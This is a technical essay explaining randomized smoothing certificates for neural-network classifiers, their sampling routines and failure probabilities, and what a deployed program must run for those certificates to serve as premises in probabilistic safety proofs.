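# Randomized smoothing certificates as premises in probabilistic safety proofs

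## Randomized smoothing and failure bounds for programs

Randomized smoothing turns a classifier, usually a neural network, into a second classifier whose answer provably stays the same when someone changes the input by less than a stated distance. The second classifier adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the original classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer. The method grew out of work on adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image too small for a person to notice that still make a network give the wrong label. Researchers have proposed many heuristic defences against these changes, but those defences lack smoothing's proven guarantee, and stronger attacks later broke most of them.

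A proof about a larger system might use that theorem. Suppose a car's software brakes whenever a camera classifier returns "stop sign". A proof that the car brakes needs a premise about the classifier, and a smoothing certificate is a natural candidate. A premise here is a statement about one component, with its conditions and its probability of being false, that the larger proof takes as given. Using a certificate this way requires the smoothing theorem with its sampling programs, and a way to carry failure probabilities through a proof about a program.

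The demand for such proofs comes from the limits of testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers can always miss a serious failure, so AI systems in safety-critical roles need quantitative guarantees, such as a sound upper bound on the probability of violating a safety specification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares such bounds to the standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but acknowledges that current methods cannot yet give strong assurance about frontier systems.

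### The smoothed classifier

Call the ordinary trained network f, the base network. It takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one class. Let ε be Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, meaning d independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, one for each number in x. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give on the noisy input:

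g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c).

A single run of f on one noisy copy of x is a vote. Nobody can compute the probabilities in this definition exactly for a neural network, so in practice one estimates them from votes. But once f, σ and x are fixed, g(x) has one value (barring exact ties), whether or not anyone knows it.

The theorem's guarantees apply only to the smoothed classifier g, which can disagree with the base network f about the same input. For example, noise may remove the detail that identifies a photograph, so that g mislabels an image that f labels correctly. The two always agree when f is a linear classifier with two classes.

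Distance here means Euclidean (ℓ2) distance, so for a change δ to the input, ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, for images, a distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness levels (the full range), a hundred pixels by 25 levels, or a thousand by 8.

### The theorem and why it holds

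The theorem uses one function from statistics, Φ(t), which is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is at or below t. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability to a threshold. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues runs as follows. Suppose that, on noisy copies of x, f returns class c_A with probability at least p_A and returns each other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A ≥ p_B. Then g(x + δ) = c_A for every change δ with ‖δ‖ < R, where

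R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

R is the certified radius. This statement contains no failure probability. If p_A and p_B bound the true probabilities, no change inside the radius alters g's answer, even one chosen by an attacker who knows f completely. The theorem places no conditions on f, which can have any architecture and size and can even be random. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still starts from this formula and stresses the same black-box property.

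The proof for two classes contains an intermediate result that is useful on its own. For a fixed change δ, the noisy copies of x form a Gaussian cloud centred on x, and the noisy copies of x + δ form the same cloud shifted by δ. The proof must show that f assigns c_A to more than half of the shifted cloud, given only that f assigns c_A to at least a fraction p_A of the original cloud. To do this, it considers every base network consistent with that fact and finds the one that gives c_A the smallest share of the shifted cloud. If that share is more than half, then c_A's share under f is also more than half.

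Building this worst case means choosing a region that holds p_A of the original cloud and as little as possible of the moved one. The points to include are those where the moved cloud is thin compared with the original. For two Gaussians with the same σ, the ratio of the moved density to the original density at a point z equals exp(aδᵀz + b), where a = 1/σ² and b does not depend on z. The ratio therefore depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it grows in that direction. The region with the least moved mass is everything on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ:

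δᵀ(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p_A).

In other words, the worst-case base network is a linear classifier. (The rigorous version of this step is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the most powerful statistical test.)

What remains is to measure the region twice. In the original cloud, δᵀ(z − x) has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖δ‖, so the region holds exactly p_A. Moving the cloud by δ raises that mean to ‖δ‖² and leaves the spread alone, so the region's share of the moved cloud is

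Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is the shifted-probability bound. It gives the lowest probability that a vote at x + δ goes to c_A, so it limits how much g's preference for c_A can weaken. When the bound is above one half, which happens exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), g still returns c_A. With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A), so the general formula for R reduces to the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With more classes, a second flat boundary shows that any rival class has probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ) at x + δ, and R is the distance at which this upper bound equals the lower bound for c_A.

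Earlier proofs for Gaussian smoothing gave radii smaller than R, and no proof can give a larger one without more information about f. Cohen and colleagues show that if p_A + p_B ≤ 1, then for any δ longer than R there is a base network with the same probabilities at x for which g(x + δ) is a different class. *Position* (2025), a critique of the security that certificates provide, still rates this worst-case approach as the best-performing way to derive certificates.

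A small R, however, is only weak evidence that g's prediction changes nearby. Cohen and colleagues construct a base network for which g returns the same class at every input, yet the theorem certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero. This is tolerable in a safety proof because a radius that is too short makes the premise less useful without making it false.

### One certificate worked through

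Take σ = 0.5, and suppose f returns c_A on noisy copies of x with probability at least 0.99. All other classes together then have at most 0.01, so p_B = 0.01 will do, and

R = (0.5/2)(2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16.

Any change to the input shorter than about 1.16 leaves g's answer at c_A. The shifted-probability bound shows how the margin shrinks on the way out:

| Size of the change, ‖δ‖ | Least probability that a vote goes to c_A |
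|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.63 |
| 1.16 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 |

At 1.5, the certificate guarantees nothing. Near the edge of the certified range, at 1.1 for example, it still guarantees g's class, but that class may have only 55 percent of the votes. A program that samples a limited number of votes may not be able to reliably determine which class is ahead.

The noise is much larger than the change it protects against. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 194, while the certified radius is 1.16. This is roughly why the method works, since noise on this scale masks a small deliberate change. It also makes a value like 0.99 hard to reach. A network trained only on clean photographs has not been trained to recognise objects under heavy noise, so Cohen and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the training images. *Laplace-Bridged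 Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy drops sharply without that step.

Adding more noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs, the smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues with noise level σ = 0.25 labelled 67 percent of test images correctly, and 49 percent correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. At σ = 0.5, it labelled 57 percent correctly, and 37 percent correctly with a certified radius of at least 1.0. Raising σ to 1.0 made a radius of 3.0 possible for 12 percent of the images, but reduced plain accuracy to 44 percent.

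### The prediction and certification routines

The theorem starts from p_A, and nobody has p_A. Cohen and colleagues supply two programs that work from votes. The prediction routine, PREDICT, answers the question "what is g(x)?". It takes f, σ, x, a number of votes n and an error level α, and it does the following:

1. Draw n noise vectors, run f on x plus each of them, and count the votes for each class.
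2. Find the leading class and the runner-up, with counts n_A and n_B.
3. Run a two-sided binomial test of the hypothesis that these n_A + n_B votes came from a fair coin, and take its p-value.
4. If the p-value is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain, that is, return no class.

With 100 votes and α = 0.001, a split of 65 to 30 (with 5 votes for other classes) passes the test, and PREDICT returns the leading class. With a split of 60 to 35, PREDICT abstains, because a fair coin would produce a split at least that lopsided more than 1% of the time.

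Proposition 1 guarantees that for any input x, with probability at least 1 − α over the noise that PREDICT draws, PREDICT either abstains or returns g(x). It therefore returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most α, the per-call error. This happens only if such a class leads the count and its lead passes the test. The proof relies on a theorem by Hung and Fithian that, given that such a class leads, bounds the probability of its lead passing the test by α.

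Returning g(x) is different from returning the true label. In one ImageNet run with 100 votes per image, PREDICT returned the true label for 65 percent of the images. For another 23 percent it returned g's class, but g was wrong, and it abstained on the rest. Those 23 percent do not count against α, so a safety proof that needs the true label must establish it by some means other than Proposition 1.

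The certification routine, CERTIFY, returns a class together with a radius. It takes two vote counts, a small n₀ and a large n:

1. Draw n₀ votes and take the leading class as a guess, ĉ.
2. Draw n fresh votes and count how many go to ĉ.
3. From that count, compute a lower confidence bound p_A on the probability that f returns ĉ under noise. The bound lies above the true probability in at most a fraction α of runs.
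4. If p_A is greater than 1/2, return ĉ and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 uses fresh votes because a class that leads a batch partly by luck has an inflated share of that batch, so a lower bound on p_A computed from the same votes would be too high. Step 4 sets p_B to 1 − p_A, which assumes that a single other class has all the remaining probability. This is the worst case, but Cohen and colleagues found that networks come close to it in practice, so the assumption reduces the certified radius only slightly.

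Proposition 2 guarantees the following with probability at least 1 − α over the noise that CERTIFY draws: if CERTIFY returns a class ĉ and a radius R, then g(x + δ) = ĉ for every δ with ‖δ‖ < R. This can fail only if the confidence bound on ĉ's probability exceeds the true value. A wrong guess in step 1 cannot make it fail on its own, because the true probability of a wrong class is at most one half, so a valid bound cannot exceed one half and CERTIFY abstains.

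In the worked example, about 99,100 votes for c_A out of 100,000 would be enough for CERTIFY to report p_A of at least 0.99 at α = 0.001. Certifying one ImageNet image with that many votes took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, while PREDICT with 100 votes took 0.15 seconds. Because 110 seconds is too long for a camera in a moving car, a designer who wants certificates will probably compute them before deployment and run a faster procedure on the road.

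Both propositions hold for each input x separately. The probability is over the routine's own noise, so it does not matter how x arose, provided that nobody picks x after seeing the noise.

### Carrying failure probabilities through a proof

A system that calls these routines can fail in several places, and its designer wants a single bound on the probability of any failure. The standard tool is the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several bad events is at most the sum of their probabilities. Aspnes (2020) gives a short proof in *Notes on Randomized Algorithms*. It replaces each event with the part not covered by earlier events. These parts cover the same outcomes as the original events but don't overlap, so their probabilities add up exactly to the probability that at least one event happens. Each part is also at most as likely as the event it came from.

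The union bound makes no assumption about how the events relate to each other. If two bad events each have probability 0.01, the probability of at least one is 0.02 if they never coincide, 0.0199 if they are independent, and 0.01 if they always occur together. The union bound gives 0.02 in every case. For rare independent events, this is only slightly above the true probability, and the prover does not have to establish independence, which would be hard for two components built around the same neural network. Aspnes describes the bound's typical use as an error budget, in which one decides how much failure probability the whole algorithm may have and then divides that amount among the things that can go wrong.

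Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *A program logic for union bounds*, build this kind of accounting into a formal logic for programs that make random choices. Its basic statement, called a judgement, has four parts: a program c, a condition on the state in which c starts, a condition on the state in which it ends, and a number β. They write the conditions as Φ and Ψ. Since Φ already denotes the normal distribution function, Pre and Post are safer names:

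⊢_β c : Pre ⇒ Post

The judgement means that from any state satisfying Pre, program c ends in a state satisfying Post, except with probability at most β, where β is called the failure index. For deterministic programs, when β = 0, the judgement is a statement of ordinary Hoare logic, the standard formalism for proving that a program started under one condition finishes under another.

Pre and Post are claims about the values of the program's variables at one moment, such as "x is at most 10", and each is either true or false of a given state. Only β involves probability, so one can reason about outcomes with ordinary logic and do the arithmetic on β separately.

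A small program shows how it works. Let c draw a whole number x from the discrete Laplace distribution centred on 0 with scale parameter 1, which makes each value k appear with probability proportional to exp(−|k|). (Barthe and colleagues use Laplace noise in all their example programs.) The probabilities of all the values beyond 4 in either direction add up to about 0.0099, which is below 0.01, so this judgement holds:

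⊢_0.01 (draw x) : true ⇒ |x| ≤ 4

The precondition "true" allows any starting state. If a second number y is drawn the same way, then by the union bound, |x| ≤ 4 and |y| ≤ 4 both hold except with probability at most 0.02. When both hold, |x + y| ≤ 8 follows by arithmetic, so this step adds nothing to the failure index. Choosing β = 0.001 for each draw lowers the failure bound but weakens the limit on each number from 4 to 7. CERTIFY has the same tradeoff, since a smaller α lowers p_A and shortens the radius.

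The logic cannot use the independence of random events, so it cannot multiply the small failure probabilities of a component and its backup to bound the probability that both fail. Barthe and colleagues also define the logic only for discrete distributions, whereas Gaussian noise is continuous.

If we set that last point aside, the guarantee for PREDICT fits the form directly. The program is the single instruction "set y to the output of PREDICT on x", Pre is "true", Post is "y is an abstention, or y = g(x)", and the failure index is α. For CERTIFY, Post becomes "the routine abstained, or g returns the stated class everywhere within the stated radius of x", and the failure index is again α. Both are legitimate postconditions because g(x) is a definite value, even though its definition involves probabilities and no program computes it.

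The translation is easy, but it does not complete the proof. Both postconditions are about g, while the proof about the car needs one about what the car's software returned for the sign in front of it. Small differences between g and that software can invalidate the argument. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) considers a system that discards nine out of ten noisy inputs, perhaps because they look implausible, and counts votes among the rest. If one class gets 90 percent of those votes, putting 0.9 into the formula with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.64. But the probability that a noisy copy is both kept and given that label may be only 0.09. The standard proof applies to that probability and not to the share of votes among the kept inputs, so no theorem supports the radius of 0.64.

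What must be true of the deployed program and the inputs it receives before "g returns this class within distance R" can be used as a step in a proof about the whole system, and how much does that step add to β?

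## What the deployed program must run

A certificate for the smoothed classifier g supports a claim about a program only if that program computes g, or something that a theorem relates to g. An engineer might easily overlook this, run CERTIFY on a set of images, obtain good radii, and then deploy the base classifier f, because one run of f takes a hundredth of the compute of even a small vote. The certificate would not support a claim about that system, because no theorem connects the two.

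### Running the base network once

Suppose inputs are one-dimensional, σ = 0.5, and f returns class B within 0.01 of x and class A everywhere else. A noisy copy of x falls within 0.01 of x with probability 0.016, so f returns A on a noisy copy with probability 0.984. Hence g(x) = A, with a certified radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.984) ≈ 1.07. But f(x) = B, so a system that runs f once on x, without noise, returns B.

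The mismatch can be much larger for images. With the same σ, noise on a 224 by 224 colour image has a length of about 194, so noisy copies practically never fall near x. If the base network f returned B at every point within distance 100 of x and A everywhere else, CERTIFY with 100,000 votes and α = 0.001 would count only votes for A. It would return A with a radius of 1.9, the largest that this many votes can support. The smoothed classifier would return A at every point of the certified ball, while the base network would return B.

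The smoothed classifier g depends on the base classifier f only through the probability that f returns each class under Gaussian noise, and any single point has probability zero under that noise. Changing f(x) to any other class would therefore leave g unchanged at every input, so the certificate is compatible with every possible value of f(x). In the logic of Barthe and colleagues, the certificate gives no failure index below 1 for the judgement "run f once on x, and the result equals g(x)".

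Checking that f and g agree on the reference images does not show that g's certificates hold for f. Suppose f labels x correctly but returns the wrong label B in a small region at distance 0.3 from x. An attacker who finds this region has an adversarial perturbation of the kind smoothing is meant to handle, even though the certificate for g at x is still true.

The one exception is a two-class linear classifier f(x) = sign(wᵀx + b), for which Cohen and colleagues prove that f and g coincide. Its boundary is flat, so a Gaussian centred on x has more than half its mass on x's side. A vote goes to the positive class with probability Φ((wᵀx + b)/(σ‖w‖)), which exceeds one half exactly when wᵀx + b is positive. The theorem's radius also equals the true distance from x to the boundary, |wᵀx + b|/‖w‖.

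This doesn't help with deep networks, because their boundaries would have to be flat across the whole region that the noise covers. A network that is nearly linear within distance 1 of x can behave in any way at distance 194, where the noisy samples that decide the vote lie. A truly linear classifier doesn't need smoothing, because the distance to its boundary can be calculated directly. The smoothed classifier is a procedure that calls a neural network many times (Cohen and colleagues stress that it "is not itself a neural network"), and a deployed system has to run some version of that procedure.

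### Certifying a known input, then predicting

The first valid program does part of the work during verification and the rest at run time. It requires a reference input x₀ that the designer has before deployment.

```
Before deployment, for the reference input x₀:
    (c, R) ← CERTIFY(f, σ, x₀, n₀, n, α_c)
    if CERTIFY abstains, there is no premise for x₀

At run time, for the received input x:
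    y ← PREDICT(f, σ, x, m, α_p)
    return y          (a class, or an abstention)
```

The premise is that if ‖x − x₀‖ < R, then y is either c or an abstention, except with probability at most α_c + α_p. The certificate is false with probability at most α_c, and PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most α_p. By the union bound, the probability that either happens is at most α_c + α_p. If neither happens, g(x) = c because x lies inside the certified ball, and PREDICT returns g(x) or abstains. With α_c and α_p both set to 0.001, the failure index is 0.002.

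An attacker may read the certificate before choosing x without weakening the proof, because a true certificate covers every point of the ball at once. But the attacker must not know the noise that PREDICT is about to draw. CERTIFY and PREDICT must also use the same f and σ. Otherwise they refer to two different smoothed classifiers, and a certificate for one does not apply to the other.

This program takes little compute at run time, with 100 runs of f per decision in the smallest setting that Cohen and colleagues report. Its weakness is that each input must be very close to a stored reference input. Changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 image by one brightness level out of 255 moves the image a distance of about 1.52, which is outside the radius of 1.16 from the worked example. Two photographs of the same stop sign differ by far more than that, so a camera on a road hardly ever delivers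 an input within the certified distance of a stored one. The program suits a system that receives possibly altered copies of known inputs, such as stored files or a fixed catalogue of images.

### Certifying the input that arrives

A system without reference inputs can run CERTIFY on each input x̃ it receives. This input may be a perturbed version of a clean input x that the system never observes. The designer fixes in advance the largest perturbation r that the proof must cover.

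```
At run time, for the received input x̃:
    (y, R) ← CERTIFY(f, σ, x̃, n₀, n, α)
    if CERTIFY abstains, or R ≤ r: return an abstention
    return y
```

The premise is that for any clean input x with ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ r, the program returns g(x) or abstains, except with probability at most α.

The attacker moves the clean input x to x̃, and the certified ball is centred on x̃. Euclidean distance is symmetric, so if x̃ is within r of x, a ball of radius greater than r around x̃ must contain x, wherever x is. If the certificate is true, g returns y on the whole ball, including at x. There is only one sampling routine, so the bound has only one term.

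The premise rules out only a change of answer by the attacker. As with PREDICT, the correctness of g(x) needs separate support.

The argument about the centre breaks down when the attacker's moves cannot be undone by moves of the same kind. Take a spam filter, and an attacker who may insert up to five words into a message. The clean message x is the spam, and x̃ is the spam with five harmless words added. Suppose the filter certifies that its answer on x̃ survives any five insertions. That certificate covers messages longer than x̃, and the clean message is shorter, so it is not among them. What the filter needs is a certificate against deletions from x̃. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* gives the general rule. If B(x) is the set of inputs that the attacker can produce from x, the certificate at run time must cover the inverse ball, which is the reverse set

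B⁻¹(x̃) = {x : x̃ ∈ B(x)},

that is, every clean input from which the attacker could have produced x̃. For insertions this set consists of deletions, and the other way round. For a Euclidean ball the two sets are equal, which is why image classifiers can ignore the distinction. A certificate computed in advance at a known clean input uses the ordinary set B(x₀), because there the centre really is the clean input.

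A designer can also avoid the problem by using a symmetric distance. In its text experiments, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* uses a smoothed news classifier whose certificate covers edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions alike. The classifier certified 89.3 percent of inputs against one insertion, 61.8 percent against three and 14.6 percent against five.

The price of certifying on arrival is a full run of CERTIFY for every decision.

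### One noisy vote per decision

The cheapest valid program is almost identical to the invalid one. It adds noise to the input and runs f once.

```
At run time, for the received input x:
    draw ε from the Gaussian with standard deviation σ
    return f(x + ε)
```

Its premise comes from the shifted-probability bound and does not mention g at all. If votes at a reference input x₀ go to c with probability at least p_A, and x = x₀ + δ, then the program returns something other than c with probability at most

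1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

If p_A = 0.99, σ = 0.5 and ‖δ‖ = 0.25, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326, subtracting 0.25/0.5 leaves 1.826, and Φ(1.826) = 0.966. The failure probability is therefore about 3.4 percent per call. If p_A is a confidence bound from earlier sampling, the premise must also account for α_c, the probability that this bound was too high.

A designer can lower α_p by running PREDICT with a stricter setting and accepting more abstentions, but can lower the single vote's 3.4 percent only with a better base network or a smaller perturbation. The single vote never abstains, and if f is as bad as the bound allows, it returns a wrong class about once in thirty calls. To bring the failure probability down to 0.001 at the same ‖δ‖, p_A would have to reach about 0.99983, and establishing that at α_c = 0.001 takes about 42,000 votes at x₀, all for the same class. With p_A = 0.99, a hundred votes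 at run time achieve the same failure probability, which is the reason to use PREDICT wherever time allows. If a system makes many decisions in sequence, a designer can bound the whole run at once instead of bounding each single vote separately.

The same kind of premise exists for non-Gaussian noise. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) compute the worst-case vote share at a second input for a broad class of noise distributions, constructing the worst-case classifier as the Gaussian proof does. For example, if the noise is uniform on an interval of length 2 and the input moves by 0.25, the moved interval no longer covers one eighth of the original, so a vote share of 0.99 can fall to 0.865 but no lower. For images, they use discrete noise that keeps each colour value with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces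 it at random. The resulting certificates limit the number of values an attacker may change, but not the size of each change.

### Networks trained to imitate the vote

Evaluating g requires many runs of f, so several groups have trained a second network to predict g's answer in a single run. The certificate for g does not cover this network, just as it does not cover f, because each is an ordinary network run once on an input without noise. Training constrains the second network's behaviour only at the training inputs, so it may match g at x and still give wrong answers in a small region at distance 0.3 from x.

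Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, train a surrogate to imitate g. It starts as a copy of f and learns to predict the vote shares from 10,000 noisy copies of each training image. They point out that the certificate applies to g, while the deployed system returns the surrogate's answer, and that checking whether the two agree at run time requires computing the vote the surrogate was built to avoid.

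They correct for this by calibrating on a held-out set of inputs, where they measure how far the surrogate's estimate of the top vote share exceeds a sampled lower bound on the true share. They choose an offset large enough to cover all but a set fraction of these errors and subtract it from every later estimate. If the reduced estimate is still above one half, they conclude that the surrogate's class equals g(x) and that g returns it throughout the corresponding radius. This method takes one network run per image instead of 10,000. On four image benchmarks, the share of images it classified correctly with a positive radius stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the share under ordinary sampling.

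This is a much weaker premise than the output of CERTIFY. The main comparison used a failure level of 0.25, although Park and colleagues also tested levels down to 0.01. The probability is an average over inputs drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set, and the rate of false conclusions can be higher than that average among inputs with a positive radius. A more serious problem is that when an attacker perturbs x, the deployed system runs the surrogate on x + δ, which the attacker chose and which therefore does not come from the calibration distribution. The fact that g is constant around x doesn't help, because the system never evaluates g.

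*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* avoids this last problem by building the perturbation into the calibration. Its program takes the label from a majority of 50 votes, then runs f once more with noise and accepts the label if the top score exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set using a few hundred unlabelled images on which the full certificate was run. For any perturbation up to the stated size, the guarantee limits how often the program accepts a label that the perturbation has flipped, by default to 5 percent. This rate is again an average over clean inputs, so the guarantee cannot serve as a premise about one particular stop sign, but it does apply to the program that runs.

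A third approach replaces the vote with a formula. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* approximates the network near x by a linear function, calculates how noise would spread through it, and samples from the resulting distribution over classes instead of running f on noisy images. The resulting vote share goes into the usual radius formula. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, with σ = 0.5 and a network trained without noise, the paper reports certifying a radius of 0.5 for 81.1 percent of test images, compared with 0.8 percent for the usual vote over noisy images.

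The gain is a reason to doubt the formula. A radius of 0.5 at this σ requires the returned class to receive at least 84 percent of the votes. With 100,000 real votes, CERTIFY could establish a majority for the correct class on only 8.4 percent of the images. If both figures describe the same network and images, as the comparison implies, then for more than 70 percent of the images the formula gives a vote share that is inconsistent with the actual votes. Sampling error is far too small to explain this. The likely cause is the linear approximation, which is accurate for small noise, whereas noise with σ = 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28. The paper proves a bound on a later step, which replaces one distribution over classes with a simpler one, but that bound does not cover the linear approximation. The smoothing theorem also does not apply to the formula as a classifier in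 its own right, because the proof needs one fixed function whose noisy inputs shift when x shifts, and here the function itself changes with x.

### Smoothing without sampling

For some kinds of perturbation, a program can compute the vote exactly, which removes the sampling terms α_c and α_p. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) does this for ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all the input values.

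Their method picks a random threshold for each pixel value, uniformly between 0 and 2λ, instead of adding noise. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and λ is at least 0.5. A threshold below 1 splits the range into two pieces, and the program replaces the pixel value with the middle of the piece that contains it. If the threshold is 1 or more, the program replaces the value with 0.5, whatever it was. When an input x changes to x + δ, the i-th processed value differs only if its threshold falls between the old value and the new one, which has probability |δᵢ|/(2λ). By the union bound, the two processed images differ with probability at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), so no class can gain or lose more than that share of the votes.

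The union bound holds even when the thresholds are dependent, so one random number can set all of them, as long as each threshold is uniform on its own. Digital images have only 256 brightness levels, so the shared number has only 2λq distinguishable settings, where q = 255 is the number of steps between levels. The program tries every setting, which makes the computation exact.

```
K ← 2λq
for k = 1, ..., K:
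    set all thresholds from fixed offsets shifted by k steps,
        wrapping round at 2λ
    replace each pixel value by the middle of its piece
    run f on the result and count the class
return the leading class, and the radius λ(n_A − n_B)/K
```

With λ = 4 the program runs f 2,040 times. If 90 percent of the runs return A and the other 10 percent return B, the radius is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. At run time, the same enumeration is certain to return A on any digital image within ℓ1 distance 3.2 of x₀. The premise has a sampling failure index of zero, and the program never abstains for lack of votes. Levine and Feizi add that exact counts permit a certificate even when the leading class has less than half of the votes, a case in which CERTIFY never issues one.

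The smoothed classifier here differs from g, so certificates obtained with Gaussian noise do not apply to it. Its radius is also measured in ℓ1 distance rather than Euclidean distance. On a 224 by 224 colour image, a change with a Euclidean length of only 0.01 can have an ℓ1 length of 3.9. The ℓ1 radius of 3.2 is therefore a useful premise against an attacker who changes a few pixels a lot, but almost useless against one who changes every pixel slightly.

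No comparable program exists for Gaussian smoothing of large networks. Levine and Feizi discuss a 2020 deterministic method for Euclidean distance whose running time grows exponentially with the number of input values. Its designers make it practical by smoothing only a small internal layer and limiting the sensitivity of the earlier layers by other means, but they do not expect it to scale to ImageNet. Reusing one fixed list of noise vectors makes the program deterministic but does not help, because the program then takes a vote over a finite list of points, and an attacker who knows the list can look for a perturbation that fools f at most of them.

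A sticker on a road sign can change one region of the image without limit, so it requires another kind of certificate. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides deterministic certificates for this case. The program runs f on a finite set of partial views of the image, chosen so that a patch can touch only a limited number of them, and takes a vote. For example, if the image is 224 pixels wide, each view might show a vertical band of 20 columns, with one band starting at every column and wrapping round at the edge. A patch 42 columns wide then touches 61 of the 224 bands. If one class leads by more than 122 votes, no such patch can change the result, whatever the patch contains.

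A program can also compute the vote share exactly if the base classifier is restricted. Lee and colleagues use decision trees on binary inputs in which each input value appears at most once in the tree, with noise that keeps each value with probability a and flips it otherwise. The program works from the leaves to the root. At each node it adds a times the result for the branch the input would follow and 1 − a times the result for the other branch. The result at the root is the exact vote share, and a similar recursion finds the worst possible change of any given number of values. They applied the method to predicting a biophysical property of molecules from 1,024 yes-or-no features. It depends on the structure of the tree and has no counterpart for deep networks.

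### What the programs cost

Sampling times have changed little from the 110 seconds (CERTIFY) and 0.15 seconds (PREDICT) that Cohen and colleagues needed per ImageNet image in 2019. On CIFAR-10, CERTIFY took them 15 seconds. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* timed ordinary certification with 100,000 votes in 2026, both on a data-centre processor and on small devices of the sort that a vehicle or robot might carry:

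| Device | Base network | Images | Seconds per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 123.5 |
| NVIDIA A100 | ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 9.8 |
| Jetson Orin Nano | ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 91.8 |
| Jetson Orin Nano | SqueezeNet | CIFAR-10 | 33.3 |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | SqueezeNet | CIFAR-10 | 690.9 |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | ShuffleNet | CIFAR-10 | 240.2 |

The ImageNet figure is higher than in 2019 despite the faster processor, but the 2026 measurement used ViT-B/16 instead of ResNet-50. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 1.7 kilometres in 123.5 seconds.

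The obvious way to save time is to use fewer votes, and this weakens the certificates less than one might expect. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* uses 2,000 runs per ImageNet image, 50 for the label and 1,950 for the radius, and still certifies 70 percent of images at a radius of 0.14. At the A100's rate, 2,000 runs would take about 2.5 seconds. For text, *AdaptDel* (2025), which smooths a classifier by deleting words at random, uses 1,000 runs to choose the class and 4,000 to certify it, and these runs take up most of the total time.

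A program can also stop sampling once it has enough votes to decide, as long as its confidence bound is valid whenever it stops. In the 2026 timings, one such method cut the average time to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet and 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10, and certified almost the same share of images at each radius. Two other adaptive methods that Park and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 saved less, averaging 5,883 and 7,281 runs against a fixed budget of 10,000.

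The approximate programs are faster still. Setting up the surrogate of Park and colleagues takes as much computation as certifying 50,000 to 100,000 inputs by sampling, but each input then takes only one run. The threshold method in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* takes 51 runs per image. A second mode, which computes the full certificate whenever the threshold rejects an input, averages 829 runs per image, and its guarantee still holds only on average over inputs.

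Certifying in advance means the longest computation happens before deployment. Park and colleagues calculate from the 2019 timing that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes more than 1,500 hours on one graphics card, which is a lot for a research group but manageable for a car maker. The deployed program then needs to run only PREDICT for each decision. If time is proportional to the number of votes, 100 votes take about 0.12 seconds for the ImageNet network on the A100, 0.09 seconds for ResNet-110 on the Jetson and 0.7 seconds for SqueezeNet on the Raspberry Pi.

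## How sampling error enters the bound

Both α_c and α_p arise because the program estimates probabilities by counting votes. The designer chooses their values, and small values require few extra samples. Keeping those values valid takes more care when people tune networks, repeat runs and issue thousands of certificates.

### From a count of votes to p_A

CERTIFY counts k votes for the guessed class out of n, and must turn that count into a number that rarely exceeds the class's true probability p. Cohen and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, a method from 1934. It rules out every candidate value q under which k or more votes would have probability at most α, and returns the lower end of what remains:

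p_A = inf {q : P(Bin(n, q) ≥ k) > α}

Bin(n, q) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability q. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to perceptual hashes (short fingerprints for recognising known images), gives an equivalent formula that is easier to compute: for k above zero, p_A is the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1.

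The bound can exceed p only if the count is so high that the probability under p of a count at least that high is at most α. Together, all such counts have probability at most α, which is where α_c comes from. This argument holds only if the votes are independent and the designer fixed n in advance.

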